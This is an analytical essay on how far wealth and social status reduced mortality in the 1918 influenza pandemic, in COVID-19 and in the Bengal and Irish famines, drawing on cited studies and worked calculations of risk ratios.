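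In Sydenstricker's nine cities, however, the poor still fell ill more often in autumn, perhaps because the summer wave had missed some of those places. A similar reversal may explain why 1918 was the only year of the twentieth century in which Black Americans had lower influenza mortality than white Americans. *Race and 1918 Influenza Pandemic in the United States* describes the hypothesis that crowded living conditions had exposed more Black Americans to the milder early waves, but notes that nobody has tested it properly.

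Military records are consistent with part of that idea. *Health disparities in past influenza pandemics* (D'Adamo, Schnake-Mahl and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which Black soldiers caught influenza less than half as often as white soldiers but were more likely to die once they had it. Earlier exposure could have lowered their infection rate, but not by enough to offset the higher death rate among those who fell ill, and their excess mortality was still higher than that of white soldiers.

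### Class and work in Sweden

The largest study of individuals covers Sweden, where influenza and pneumonia killed about 35,000 of 5.8 million people, or 0.6%. *Social Class and Excess Mortality in Sweden During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* (Bengtsson, Dribe and Eriksson, 2018) linked the 1910 census to later deaths among people aged 30 to 59. Because the death records did not give causes, the study measured how far each class's mortality between July 1918 and June 1919 rose above its earlier level. The estimates adjust for age, family circumstances and place of residence.

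| Class | Rise in men's mortality | Rise in women's mortality |
|---|---|---|
| White-collar | 62% | 60% |
| Skilled manual | 69% | 55% |
| Low-skilled manual | 110% | 78% |
| Unskilled manual | 83% | 75% |
| Farmers | 44% | 64% |

Before the pandemic, white-collar men and low-skilled workers died at almost the same rate. If that rate was about 0.8% a year, the pandemic killed an additional 0.5% of the white-collar men and 0.9% of the low-skilled workers. The European nobility also did better than others during plague, despite having no clear advantage in normal years.

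But mortality did not fall steadily from the bottom of the scale to the top. The study did not detect lower mortality among white-collar men than among skilled workers, and farmers did better than both. If food and housing fully explained the differences, each step up the scale should have helped. Bengtsson and colleagues suggest that contact with other people at work may have mattered. Farmers' lower mortality fits this idea if they worked mostly with their own families. The smaller class differences among women also fit, because most wives were classed by their husband's job and didn't work regularly outside the home.

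The white-collar group made up an eighth of the sample and ranged from business owners to bookkeepers and teachers. The farmers included both smallholders and large landowners. The results therefore cannot show whether the richest few hundred Swedes had a special advantage.

In Auckland, New Zealand, influenza killed 6.4 of every 1,000 residents in five well-to-do suburbs and 9.1 in three working-class ones. But three studies of New Zealand soldiers found no link between a man's death from influenza and his job before he enlisted. Soldiers of all backgrounds shared sleeping quarters, food and medical care, which may have removed the advantages that class gave civilians. The studies may also have missed a modest difference, because the army selected healthy men.

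Researchers studying American cities have mostly compared districts rather than individuals. Grantz and colleagues found that illiteracy in Chicago predicted higher mortality after adjustment for age and other social conditions. They also estimated how many people each infected person would infect in a population without immunity. This number was higher in districts with more crowding, illiteracy and unemployment, which suggests that the virus spread faster there. *Lessons (Not) Learned* mapped deaths in the same city and found the highest rates in white, immigrant and Black neighbourhoods near industrial areas. Industrial smoke, dangerous work and poor housing occurred together there, so mapping deaths doesn't show which of them raised mortality.

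D'Adamo and colleagues cite a comparison of cities across the country, in which those with the most illiterate residents had 21 more excess deaths per 10,000 people than those with the fewest. That difference is about 0.2% of the population, while the country as a whole lost about 0.7%.

### What the pooled estimate means

Mamelund and colleagues pooled 46 estimates from 35 studies and found an odds ratio of 1.4 for low status (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 1.7). This result makes it hard to argue that pandemic influenza affects all social classes equally, but it does not measure how much wealth reduced the risk of death in 1918.

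One reason is that most of the evidence concerns the much milder pandemic of 2009, which was the subject of 35 of the 44 studies in the review by Mamelund and colleagues. Only nine covered 1918. The pooled figure also mixes infection, hospital treatment and death, and the individual results varied widely. Mamelund and colleagues found no sign that the two pandemics differed, but with so few studies of 1918 they could easily have missed a real difference. They had also planned to test whether journals had favoured studies that found a social gap, but dropped the test because the studies were too different from one another. If journals did favour such studies, the true average could be lower.

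The odds ratio also exaggerates gaps in illness, because illness was common, but not gaps in deaths, which were rare. In Bergen, 48.1% of people in two-room apartments fell ill at some point, compared with 42.9% of those in the largest apartments. The relative risk is 1.12, but the odds ratio is 1.23.

### Why countries differed so much more

Death rates differed much more between countries than between classes in Nordic cities. Murray and colleagues compared 27 countries, 24 American states and nine Indian provinces. According to *Not the great equalizers*, they found that mortality in India, then under British rule, was 40 times Denmark's.

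That ratio depends heavily on how few Danes died. If India's death rate had been forty times Sweden's, 24% of its roughly 300 million people, or more than 70 million, would have died. That would hardly leave room for deaths elsewhere in a world total of 50 to 100 million. Comparing Sweden with the whole world depends less on any one country. Sweden lost 0.6% of its people and the world lost 2.5 to 5%, so the average person was four to eight times as likely to die as the average Swede.

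Differences in exposure cannot explain this. In Bergen 45% of people reported falling ill, so even if everyone in a poorer country had caught the virus, its death rate would have been only a little over twice Bergen's if the sick had been no more likely to die. In the Norwegian and American surveys, 1 to 2% of those who fell ill died. At that rate, a country where everyone fell ill would have lost a smaller share of its people than the world as a whole did. If the estimates of the world toll are roughly right, infected people in poorer countries must have been much more likely to die.

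The most likely reasons are hunger and existing disease. Influenza usually killed by leading to bacterial pneumonia. Mamelund cites research in which undernourishment weakened people's resistance to bacteria, though it did not make them more likely to catch a virus like influenza. Influenza was also more dangerous to people with tuberculosis. Within Kristiania, tuberculosis killed 2.9 of every 1,000 people a year in Grønland and 0.8 in Frogner.

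Basic nursing probably mattered too, although doctors had no cure. Patients needed someone to bring them food and water and keep them warm for a week or more. Workers without savings may also have kept working too long after falling ill or gone back too early, which Mamelund thinks increased their risk of pneumonia.

In Norway, public policy kept the poor from falling further behind during the war. Prices rose by more than 160% while average pay rose by 90%, but the government capped some prices, banned food exports and issued discount stamps for food and fuel. Some schools and workplaces served free meals. Working-class families in Kristiania switched to cheaper foods such as fish and whole milk, and their calorie intake did not fall between 1914 and 1917. It may have dropped close to the minimum for men in heavy jobs when rationing tightened in early 1918, but the poor of Kristiania mostly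 had enough to eat when the pandemic began.

Poor people in British India had much lower incomes than those in Denmark, and their government did not answer to them. Both could have raised the death rate by worsening food supply, general health and care for the sick. Comparing India with Denmark cannot separate the effect of colonial rule from that of poverty, because India had both.

Murray and colleagues' results suggest that average income mattered a great deal. After adjusting for latitude, they found that a place with 10% higher income per person had 9 to 10% lower mortality. At that rate, doubling income would roughly halve deaths. An analysis of 351 medical districts in Norway found a similar relationship with average wealth. One reason for the smaller gaps within Norway may therefore be that its districts differed less in wealth than Norway and India did.

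The relationship between income and mortality was weaker for individuals than for countries. A senior official in Kristiania earned at least four times as much as a factory worker. If personal income had mattered as much as a country's average income, his risk of death would have been about a quarter of the worker's, but the bourgeoisie died at about two-thirds of the working-class rate. A rich country has better-fed people, less tuberculosis and less crowding, which protect its poorer residents too. A rich person can buy good food and a large apartment but can still catch influenza from servants, colleagues and shopkeepers. A wealthy family in India could buy food and nursing but lived among many more people who could not, so national averages can't show whether it was as safe as a wealthy family in Norway.

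## How far did money reduce the risk of dying of COVID-19?

COVID-19 spread through the air in waves, as influenza had in 1918, but researchers have far better records of it. In Sweden, they can match each death to the person's income and education. Vaccines arrived within a year, so researchers can see how the gap in death rates between rich and poor changed once medicine could prevent severe illness.

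### Income and education in Sweden

*A population-based cohort study of socio-demographic risk factors for COVID-19 deaths* (Drefahl, Wallace and colleagues, 2020) linked every recorded COVID-19 death in Sweden up to 7 May 2020 to official data on 7.8 million adults. Among people aged 65 and under, the third with the lowest incomes died at 5.4 times the rate of the third with the highest, after adjustment for education, age and other differences. Among people over 65, the ratio was 1.35. These are hazard ratios, which are close to relative risks when deaths are rare.

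The ratio of 5.4 probably overstates how much money reduced the risk of dying of COVID-19. Drefahl and colleagues used each person's own income, so the lowest third presumably included people who earned little because they were ill. A table in *How did Sweden Fail the Pandemic?* shows that working-age people in the lowest third were also four times as likely as those in the top third to die of other causes.

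*The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on mortality in Sweden* (Norström and Ramstedt, 2024) instead used education, which an illness in middle age cannot lower. It covered March 2020 to December 2021.

| Comparison | Age | Ratio for COVID-19 | Ratio for other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third by income against highest | 20–65 | 5.40 | 4.00 |
| Lowest third by income against highest | 66 and over | 1.35 | 1.45 |
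| Primary education against postsecondary | 25–64 | 4.51 | 3.33 |
| Primary education against postsecondary | 65 and over | 1.66 | 1.60 |

In both studies, the working-age ratio for COVID-19 was about 1.35 times the ratio for other causes. Among older people, the two ratios were nearly the same. So better-off Swedes had most of their pandemic advantage in other years too, and COVID-19 mainly multiplied risks that were already unequal. The extra working-age gap is uncertain in the income data, where the 95% confidence interval around 5.4 runs from 3.5 to 8.4, but the education data show a similar extra gap.

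The ratios are a poor guide to how many lives the advantage saved. Over the 22 months, Norström and Ramstedt's monthly rates add up to 41 deaths per 100,000 working-age people with primary education and 9 per 100,000 with postsecondary education, a difference of 32. For people aged 65 and over, the totals are about 717 and 433. That difference of 284 is nine times as large, although the ratio is much smaller.

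Löve, Priebe and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional inequalities in COVID-19 hospitalisation and mortality*, followed Sweden's whole adult population from March 2020 to March 2022, during which 15,895 people, or 0.2% of adults, died of COVID-19. Their higher-income group contained 65% of people under 70 and 30% of older people. Its members' risk of dying of COVID-19 was 0.70 times that of everyone in the same age band for those under 70, and 0.80 times for older people. For people with a higher education, the equivalent figures were lower, at 0.54 and 0.63. These figures do not adjust for age within each band. If the oldest people in each band had the least schooling, education would look more protective than it was.

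After adjusting for sex, education and country of birth, Löve and colleagues found that low income did not predict death among people under 70 until the wave that began in July 2021. This seems to contradict the ratio of 5.4, but the two studies measured income differently. Löve and colleagues accounted for household size and income, so someone too ill to work but married to a manager would count as well-off. Their low-income group under 70 probably also included many students, who rarely died of COVID-19. *Individual and neighborhood risk factors of hospital admission and death*, which covers 1.7 million people in Sweden up to February 2021, links the lowest income level to a doubled risk of death, a result between the other two.

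### Rich and poor districts in England and Santiago

English data compare neighbourhoods rather than individuals. *COVID-19 confirmed deaths in England (to 31 December 2022)* (2023), by UKHSA, the country's public health agency, sorts neighbourhoods into five groups by deprivation. The age-adjusted death rate was 178 per 100,000 people per year in the most deprived fifth, 135, 106 and 93 in the next three groups, and 80 in the least deprived. That lowest rate was about two-thirds of the average.

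Mortality differed less between richer neighbourhoods than between poorer ones. It was 24% lower in the second most deprived fifth than in the most deprived, but only 14% lower in the least deprived fifth than in the second least deprived. If this pattern continued within the richest neighbourhoods, a multimillionaire may have had little advantage over a comfortably off neighbour.

Santiago, the capital of Chile, had wider differences in both living conditions and medical care. *Socioeconomic status determines COVID-19 incidence and related mortality in Santiago, Chile* (Mena, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) compared the city's 34 municipalities. La Pintana, the poorest, reported 76 new cases per 10,000 people in its worst week, while Vitacura, the richest, never reported more than 23 in a week. Between May and July 2020, the whole city had 1.7 times its usual number of deaths, but deaths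 among people under 80 in the two richest municipalities stayed fairly close to normal.

Mena and colleagues also estimated infection fatality, the share of all infected people, tested or not, who died. Among people under 40, it was 3.1 times as high in the poorest quarter of municipalities as in the richest. The ratio was 1.7 at ages 40 to 60 and 1.4 at ages 60 to 80, and there was no clear difference above 80. Rich residents of Santiago thus seem to have been less likely to catch the virus and, unless they were very old, more likely to survive it.

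The second advantage is less certain. Santiago had no antibody surveys to show how many people had caught the virus, so Mena and colleagues estimated infections from deaths, reported cases and test results. Their index of social status also included life expectancy and access to health care. A municipality could therefore rank low partly because its residents were already in poor health.

### Avoiding infection

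Status reduced exposure most clearly through remote work. Between May 2020 and August 2021, about 60% of Swedish executives and professionals worked from home at least two days a week, compared with 6% of people in jobs such as care work and shop work, according to Norström and Ramstedt. Better-off people were also more likely to own a car and so avoid public transport.

In Sweden, COVID-19 widened the usual mortality gap among people of working age but not among pensioners, as we would expect if work affected who died. Crowded family homes could have had a similar effect, so the pattern does not prove that work mattered. In Santiago, mobile phone location data show that people in the two richest municipalities reduced their movements by up to 61% during the full lockdown, while those in the poorest managed about 40%. Mena and colleagues think that many poorer people could not afford to stay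 at home.

A job could have many COVID-19 deaths without having many infections, though. Lewis, Dack and colleagues (2021), in *Was the risk of death among the population of teachers*, compared occupations in England and Wales during 2020 and found that those with high mortality from COVID-19 also tended to have high mortality from other causes. Part of the gap between occupations must therefore come from differences in health before the pandemic.

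Death rates among immigrants in Sweden are better evidence that exposure mattered. Men from low- and middle-income countries in the Middle East and North Africa died of COVID-19 at 3.1 times the rate of men born in Sweden, but they died of other causes 18% less often. Worse general health cannot easily explain this, because it should have raised their deaths from other causes too.

Location mattered more than income in Sweden's first wave. Men in Stockholm county died of COVID-19 at 4.5 times the rate of similar men elsewhere in the country, while men in the lowest third by income died at 1.8 times the rate of those in the highest third. On these figures, a high-earning man in Stockholm was more likely to die of COVID-19 than a low-earning man of the same age elsewhere in Sweden.

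The effect of uncrowded housing is harder to isolate. Löve and colleagues cite Swedish research that found higher risks for older people in multigenerational homes and for residents of densely populated neighbourhoods with many immigrants. People in Santiago's poorer municipalities were also more likely to live in overcrowded homes. But these groups also differed from others in work, income and health. Living without a spouse did not protect older Swedes. Those who had never married died at 1.65 times the rate of married people, possibly because more of them depended on home helpers or lived in care homes, where staff could bring in the virus.

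### Health and hospital care

The chronic illnesses that are more common among the poor made COVID-19 much more dangerous. *Epidemiological characteristics and outcomes of COVID-19 cases*, which covers 15,554 confirmed cases in Barcelona in spring 2020, reports that patients with three or more such conditions had 2.3 times the odds of dying. Prior health probably also explains much of the gap in deaths between rich and poor Swedish pensioners, since COVID-19 deaths were divided between them in almost the same proportions as deaths from other causes.

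The gap in hospital care between rich and poor areas was widest in Santiago. The south and west of the city had a quarter as many hospital beds per person as the richer east. More than 90% of COVID-19 deaths in the south and west happened outside health-care facilities, compared with 55% in the east. Patients in poorer municipalities also waited longer for test results, which gave them more time to infect others.

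These figures make it likely that poor patients died for lack of care, but we can't tell from them how many. Residents of the south and west were also more likely to be overweight, so some of the gap in deaths would have remained even with equal treatment. Prior health and hospital care together produced a 1.4- to 1.7-fold gap in infection fatality among people aged 40 to 80, so neither alone is likely to have had a larger effect.

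### How the gap changed over time

Wealth gave little protection at the very start of the pandemic, and may even have been a disadvantage. Travellers from affluent municipalities brought the virus to Chile, and skiers returning from the Alps brought much of it to Sweden. *Assessing educational disparities in COVID-19 related excess mortality in Spain* reports that in the first wave, highly educated people over 75 had higher COVID-19 mortality than others their age.

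Poor people in Santiago seemed to have an early advantage partly because they were tested less. Official counts showed infections peaking in March 2020 only in rich municipalities, where most of the testing took place. But people in poorer municipalities were already dying of COVID-19, which suggests that the virus had spread among them undetected.

Gauffin, Östergren and Cederström (2023), in *Waves of inequality*, used intensive care admissions to track how the income gap in severe COVID-19 changed in Sweden. They divided people into four groups by family income and adjusted for age, sex and region of origin. They found no significant gap in March and April 2020, but over the first wave as a whole, people in the lowest quarter were 1.27 times as likely to be admitted as those in the highest. The ratio rose to 1.55 in the wave of 2020–21 and 3.72 in the winter of 2021–22.

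Gauffin and colleagues' explanation is that money, education and connections help most once people know how to avoid a disease. In early March nobody knew who was carrying the virus, but by the autumn people with suitable jobs could work from home. Vaccines then gave people another way to protect themselves.

Sweden had offered vaccines to all adults by the last of these waves, so neither price nor priority kept poor people from getting one, but they were still less likely to be vaccinated. Adjusting for vaccination lowered the ratio from 3.72 to 2.39, so differences in vaccination accounted for about half of the poorest quarter's additional risk. Gauffin and colleagues suspect that most of the rest came from differences in prior health, because Sweden had reopened almost completely and people of all incomes were exposed.

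As the ratio rose, vaccination and the milder omicron variant made intensive care much rarer. The number of additional cases among people on lower incomes was highest in the second wave, so the rising ratio did not mean that more poor people were falling severely ill.

The ratio also did not rise in England. Between March and June 2020, mortality was 2.2 times as high in the most deprived areas as in the least deprived (139.6 against 63.4 per 100,000), according to the ONS, the national statistics office. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) put the ratio at 1.8 in 2022. The contrast with Sweden is probably due partly to age. Most of the people who died in England were over 80. People that old rarely appear in studies of intensive care, and class differences among them tend to be smaller. UKHSA also counted anyone who died within 28 days of a positive test, which by 2022 included some people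 who had died of other causes.

Spain's working-age population shows a third pattern, in which the gap between education groups was as wide in the last wave of 2021 as in the first wave. In the first wave, overall mortality rose by 21% among people with little education and 6% among the highly educated, a gap of 15 percentage points. In the last wave of 2021, it was 12% above its earlier level in the first group and 3% below in the second, which is the same gap.

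Differences in wealth between countries affected access to vaccines far more directly. Sweden began vaccinating at the end of December 2020. A few months later, most African governments were still calling for faster deliveries of foreign-made vaccines, according to *Why have so many African leaders died of COVID-19?* (Falisse, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021). Ghana and Ivory Coast had begun mass vaccination with help from Covax, a UN-backed scheme for distributing doses. Ghana's president and an Ivorian minister were among the first to receive a dose, and rumours circulated that politicians elsewhere had obtained vaccines privately. Rank could get a few people vaccinated early, but for most people the country they lived in probably mattered more than their own income.

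### Ministers, academicians and the very rich

In the 12 months to 6 February 2021, COVID-19 killed a larger share of national ministers and heads of state than of men of about the same age. Falisse and colleagues identified 24 deaths among these politicians, or 0.60% of them, compared with at most 0.17% of the men. Politicians in rich countries normally live longer than other people, according to the University of Oxford's *New study finds that politicians typically enjoy longer lives than general populations*.

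Africa accounts for most of the difference. Seventeen of the 24 leaders who died were African, and the mortality rate among African ministers and heads of state was 1.33%. The other seven deaths imply a rate of about 0.26% in the rest of the world, which is hard to distinguish from 0.17% with so few cases. Even the worldwide difference would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

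Holding office probably increased these leaders' exposure, because they had to attend cabinet meetings, parliament and rallies. More than 40% of the African countries that held an election during the year lost at least one minister, compared with 10% of the others. A rich person without public duties could have avoided such gatherings.

African politicians often go abroad for treatment, and travel restrictions may also have cut some leaders off from their usual doctors. Most of the African leaders who died did so in their own countries, though Eswatini's prime minister died after a transfer to neighbouring South Africa. Algeria's president went to a hospital in Germany and survived. One survivor proves very little, and official figures may have missed many deaths among ordinary Africans, which would make the leaders' death rate look too high by comparison. But the restrictions show that a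 buffer can fail when it depends on another country keeping its borders open.

Members of learned academies are another elite whose deaths are on record. *Analyses of academician cohorts generate biased pandemic excess death estimates* (Ioannidis, 2024, preprint) compared their deaths before and during the pandemic. Deaths among American Nobel laureates fell by 20% in 2020–22, while deaths nationwide were 14% higher than expected. Deaths among fellows of the British Academy rose by 34%, compared with 6% in Britain as a whole. Both groups were so small that the true change could have been in the opposite direction.

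Only the Chinese Academy of Engineering had a clear increase in its death rate. In the year after China abandoned its strict controls in December 2022, the rate was 158% higher than before. About 2% of members had died in a normal year, so roughly another 3% died. Even then, members aged 80 and over died at a lower rate than other Chinese men their age did before the pandemic. But a second Chinese academy of similar size had fewer than half as many deaths in the worst two months, so it is risky to generalise from either.

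Academy lists can also miss deaths, which is a form of survivorship bias. The Royal Society's website recorded no deaths among its fellows in 2023, clearly because nobody had updated it. Some of the low death rates in other academies may have the same cause.

None of these studies measures mortality among the very rich. The top groups in the Swedish and English data each contain at least a fifth of the population, and ministers and academicians are eminent but often not wealthy. Even a complete register of billionaires might include too few deaths to measure their risk, since only about one in 900 English people in their sixties died of COVID-19 each year.

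### Leaving the city

Leaving the city was the best protection that money could buy against plague, and people did it again in 2020. *Urban flight seeded the COVID-19 pandemic across the United States* (Coven, Gupta and Yao, 2022) found that the people who left American cities were disproportionately young, white and wealthy. They tended to go to areas where city residents had social ties, which suggests that many stayed with friends or family, or in second homes.

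Places that received more of these people later had more new cases. Coven and colleagues conclude that people leaving cities helped to spread the virus, so those who left passed some of the risk to their hosts and new neighbours. The results do not show whether leaving saved the lives of those who left. Many were at an age when COVID-19 rarely killed, and those who went to stay with older relatives could have put those relatives at greater risk.

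Falling populations are also an unreliable measure of flight. *Did the COVID-19 Pandemic Cause an Urban Exodus?* (2021), a brief from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, concludes that departures only partly explain why dense neighbourhoods had fewer residents in 2020.

### Low fatality and other people's work

COVID-19 killed a small share of the people it infected. By the end of 2022, England had recorded 20.5 million cases and 177,180 deaths, equal to about 0.9% of cases and about 0.3% of the population. The share of infected people who died was lower than 0.9%, because many infections were never recorded. By comparison, even among the great English landowners, about 27% died in the Black Death.

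Age also mattered far more than wealth. English people aged 80 and over died at 83 times the rate of people in their forties, while the most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods had just over twice the mortality of the least deprived fifth. A wealthy 45-year-old who survived the pandemic did so mainly because of their age. Their age would not protect them from a disease that killed young adults as readily as the 1918 influenza did.

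Professionals could protect themselves by working from home because other people still went out to staff the hospitals, run the power stations and deliver their food.

Many people who went out to work had little choice, but their risk of dying was also low. For a working-age Swede with only primary education, the chance of dying of COVID-19 over the first 22 months was about 1 in 2,400. Far fewer people might have kept going to work if the chance had been 1 in 10.

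## Who dies in a famine, and who is fed?

Money should protect people better in a famine than in an epidemic, because someone who can buy food will not starve, however many of their neighbours do. Where the state distributes food, high rank can protect people in the same way.

This protection has limits. Starving people can pass diseases to people who have enough to eat, officials can confiscate stores, and sellers can run out of food or stop accepting money.

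### Entitlement theory

Amartya Sen argued that people starve when the food they can get with what they own, including their ability to work, falls below what they need to live. He called what they can get their entitlement. A failed harvest can reduce it, but so can a lost job or a rise in prices. Osmani's *The Entitlement Approach to Famine* describes the stir Sen caused by challenging what most people then believed, that famines happened because there was too little food.

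Suppose a labourer earns 20 rupees a month, and his family of four needs 1.5 maunds of rice (a maund is about 37 kilograms). At 10 rupees a maund, the rice costs 15 rupees, which leaves 5 for everything else. If the price triples to 30 rupees and his wage stays the same, his whole wage buys two-thirds of a maund, or 44% of what his family needs. The shops may be full of rice, but his family will starve unless he can borrow, sell something or get help.

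The same price rise affects his neighbours differently. A labourer paid in rice can eat as before. A farmer who grows more than his family eats becomes richer, because each maund he sells earns three times as much. An official on 120 rupees a month has to spend more on food but can still feed his family. The table compares the official with the labourer, and its last row uses the highest price reported in Bengal in 1943.

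| Price of a maund of rice | Share of the family's needs that the labourer's whole wage buys | Share of the official's salary needed to feed a family of four |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rupees | 133% | 12.5% |
| 30 rupees | 44% | 37.5% |
| 80 rupees | 17% | 100% |

At 30 rupees the official is safe, but at 80 he has nothing left for rent or fuel. At that price, a household with ten times his salary would need only a tenth of its income for rice. As the price rises, people higher up the income scale go hungry, and the very rich are the last to be affected.

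### Bengal in 1943

Sen's best-known example is the famine of 1943–44 in Bengal, then a province of British India with about 60 million people. The famine killed two to three million of them, or 3 to 5%, according to Osmani's figures.

The famine happened during a war. Japan captured Rangoon in March 1942, which cut off Bengal's imports of Burmese rice. *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'* (Ó Gráda 2010) describes how the authorities, preparing for a Japanese invasion, removed rice from coastal districts and seized or destroyed boats that could carry ten or more people. The loss of the boats left many fishermen and boatmen without a living. The authorities also gave priority to Calcutta, where up to a million people did war-related work. In December 1942 they seized rice from mills and warehouses around the city to feed its "priority classes".

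In Calcutta, rice cost 10 rupees a maund in November 1942 and 20 in April 1943. By the second half of 1943 it cost 40 rupees on the city's black market, and it later reached 80 in parts of eastern Bengal. *Sen (1981): Poverty and Famines*, a summary of Sen's book, lists rural labourers, fishermen and artisans as the groups whose wages and employment fell furthest behind food prices.

Families with a little property sold it to buy food. After the famine, the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis and his colleagues surveyed rural survivors. *Professor Sen's explanations examined*, by Sen's critic Peter Bowbrick, gives their estimates for the 10.2 million rural families. About 16% sold or mortgaged land, 11% sold plough cattle, and in 7% the head of the household moved to a lower-status occupation. Land was a poor reserve because so many people were selling it at once. Its price had risen since 1939,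 but by less than the cost of living and much less than the price of rice, so buyers with cash could get land cheaply.

In other surveys, the share of families in debt rose between 1943 and 1944 from 22% to 51% among agricultural labourers, from 35% to 62% among cultivators, and from 34% to 57% among rent receivers and other landowners who did not farm. Ó Gráda concludes that no group was immune, but a family in debt was not necessarily close to death. These landowners could borrow against their land, and their average debt in 1944 was 116 rupees, compared with 52 for labourers. A labourer with nothing to pledge might stay out of debt because nobody would lend to him.

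These surveys measured lost property and debt, so they cannot give death rates by occupation. They also have a survivorship bias, because they missed families that had died out, which were probably more common among labourers than among landlords.

### Did Bengal run out of rice?

The main objection to Sen's account of the Bengal famine is that he understated the fall in the rice supply. His figures put the 1943 crop above that of 1941, when there was no famine. Bowbrick argues in *Professor Sen's version* that the official crop statistics were too unreliable to show this. When researchers checked official figures for Bengal's agriculture against proper sample surveys, the survey estimates ranged from 47% to 153% of the official ones. Nobody carried out such a survey of the rice crop until after the famine.

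Ó Gráda also thinks there was a real shortage. A cyclone hit the coastal district of Midnapur in October 1942, and a fungal disease damaged the main rice crop. Even in normal years Bengal grew barely enough to live on, about a pound of rice a day for each adult man or the equivalent. In February 1943 a minister estimated that the province would have 6.9 million tons and needed 9.3 million, a shortfall of about a quarter. A leading merchant put the shortfall at only a million tons, about a tenth.

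Politicians in London, Delhi and Calcutta blamed hoarders, so the government searched for hidden rice. In June 1943 it sent 30,000 temporary workers through the countryside, and in August its officers searched Calcutta. Both searches found little. A confidential memorandum that September reported about 300,000 tons in the districts and classed almost none as surplus. If merchants had been holding back large amounts, they would have sold them once the next harvest came in, and the price of rice should have collapsed. But in early 1944 it was about the same in real terms as two years earlier.

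Sen's defenders can reply that entitlement theory explains who goes without food, whether or not the food supply has fallen. One of Ó Gráda's own results supports them. He compared 24 districts and found no clear link between the fall in farm output and the rise in the death rate. Nearly two-thirds of the excess deaths between mid-1943 and mid-1944 were in eastern Bengal, where the harvest had fallen less than in the west. But the eastern districts normally needed rice from elsewhere, and their rice prices rose much higher. With only 24 districts and poor death records, this comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect of the harvest.

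Ó Gráda's evidence makes a real shortage likely, but it did not affect everyone equally. P. C. Joshi, the leader of India's Communist Party, wrote that even middling peasants were selling their land. He thought only big landlords, rich farmers and moneylenders had enough to eat.

### Ireland, where fever crossed class lines

No one disputes that food ran short in Ireland. Starting in 1845, a plant disease destroyed the potato crop several times. The famine killed about a million people, or an eighth of the population, according to *Ireland's Great Famine*.

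Most of the dead were very poor. Labourers and smallholders lived on potatoes they grew themselves, so when the crop failed they lost their food and had little to trade for anything else to eat. They also could not build up a reserve in good years, because potatoes do not keep.

Death rates varied greatly between Ireland's provinces. Mokyr and Ó Gráda (1999), in *Famine Disease and Famine Mortality*, estimate that 386 of every 1,000 people in Connacht, the worst-hit province, died between 1846 and 1850, compared with 201 in Leinster and 169 in Ulster. At the normal death rate, about 120 would have died. These figures correct for survivorship bias in the 1851 census, which asked families about relatives who had died and so missed families that had died out or emigrated. Mokyr and Ó Gráda estimate that the census recorded only about 35% of deaths in Connacht but up to 70% in Leinster. On these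 estimates, the uncorrected death rates would be about 135 per 1,000 in Connacht and 141 in Leinster, which would make the famine look no worse in Connacht than in Leinster.

About as many people left Ireland as died of the famine. In the five years from 1846, some 925,000 went to North America and perhaps 200,000 to England. McPartlin's *Diet, politics and disaster* puts total emigration between 1846 and 1855 at about 2.1 million. Emigrants had to pay a fare or find someone to pay it, so leaving was probably easier for people with some savings or relatives abroad than for the destitute. Emigration could therefore protect people of modest means, as long as another country would take them in.

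People who stayed and had enough to eat were still in danger, because few victims died of hunger itself. Mokyr and Ó Gráda estimate that starvation caused 3 to 9% of excess deaths. Roughly half came from illnesses that bad nutrition causes or worsens, such as dysentery, and the other half from diseases that spread because the famine had disrupted ordinary life. The largest group of these was "fever", which caused 28 to 31% of all excess deaths.

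Fever was mainly typhus and relapsing fever, and body lice carried both. Hungry people had little energy for washing or fetching water. Many sold their possessions or left home to look for food, and they crowded together at soup kitchens, public works and workhouses. Lice spread easily in these crowds and could reach anyone who came near.

The poor mostly caught relapsing fever, and better-off people were more likely to catch typhus, which was deadlier. Geary, in *Epidemic Diseases of the Great Famine*, adds that typhus killed the middle and upper classes at a higher rate than the poor, who may have gained some immunity from long exposure, but he gives no rates by class. Mokyr and Ó Gráda make the weaker claim that when fever struck the higher classes, they were as likely as the poor to die of it. On either view, money was of little use to someone who had already caught typhus, because doctors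 had no cure and some still bled their patients.

Deaths among doctors show how dangerous contact with the sick was. Nearly 200 doctors and medical students died in 1847, three times the usual number. Ireland had one practitioner for every 3,000 people, or about 2,700 in all, so the deaths equalled about 7% of the profession. The true share was somewhat lower because some of the dead were students. Census figures corrected for missing deaths suggest that nearly 6% of the whole population died that year. Doctors therefore seem to have died about as often as other people, even though they could afford to eat.

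Clergymen and members of relief committees also died in large numbers. Robert Traill, the vicar of Schull in County Cork, died of fever soon after the visit to a parish hut shown in a well-known newspaper drawing. Landowners who stayed at home had less contact with the sick. Some families isolated patients by blocking the sickroom door with turf, so the doctor had to crawl in through a hole in the back wall. One report from before the famine suggests that comfortable farmers were the most likely to do this. Poor families in one-room cabins could only put the patient at the other end of the room.

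A rough calculation shows how much protection food could still give. Fever and cholera caused between a third and two-fifths of all excess deaths. If better-off people had died of these two diseases as often as everyone else but had no other excess deaths, the famine would have killed 4 to 5% of them, compared with 12.5% of the whole population. Their relative risk would have been below 0.4, against 0.54 for English tenants-in-chief in the Black Death. The better-off presumably caught some of the other infections too, but many could also avoid the crowds where fever spread.

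Disease also killed people who had food. Workhouses fed the destitute, but 95 of the 800 inmates at Lurgan died in one week of February 1847 (Geary 1996, *'The Late Disastrous Epidemic'*). That is 12% of them, about the same share as the famine killed across Ireland over several years.

Rich people today would probably be safer from famine diseases than the Irish gentry were. Doctors now know how to kill lice, treat dehydration and cure typhus with antibiotics. Even before antibiotics were common, infectious disease caused few of the roughly 10,000 deaths in the western Netherlands famine of 1944–45. Mokyr and Ó Gráda attribute this to clean water, better housing and knowledge of how infections spread. But these advantages can disappear. In Leningrad in 1941–42, bombing and frost wrecked the plumbing, and The American Scholar's *The Worst of Times* describes people weakened by hunger dying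 of typhus, typhoid and dysentery.

### When the state decides who eats

Governments often take control of food during a shortage, and people then need official permission as well as money to get it. When officers searched Calcutta for hoarded rice in August 1943, they treated 1.25 maunds per person, about a third of a kilogram a day, as enough for the rest of the year. They ordered households with much more than that not to move or dispose of it. Politicians at the time were calling hoarders "national enemies". The officers found few large hoards, but a family that had prudently stocked up could still lose control of its stores.

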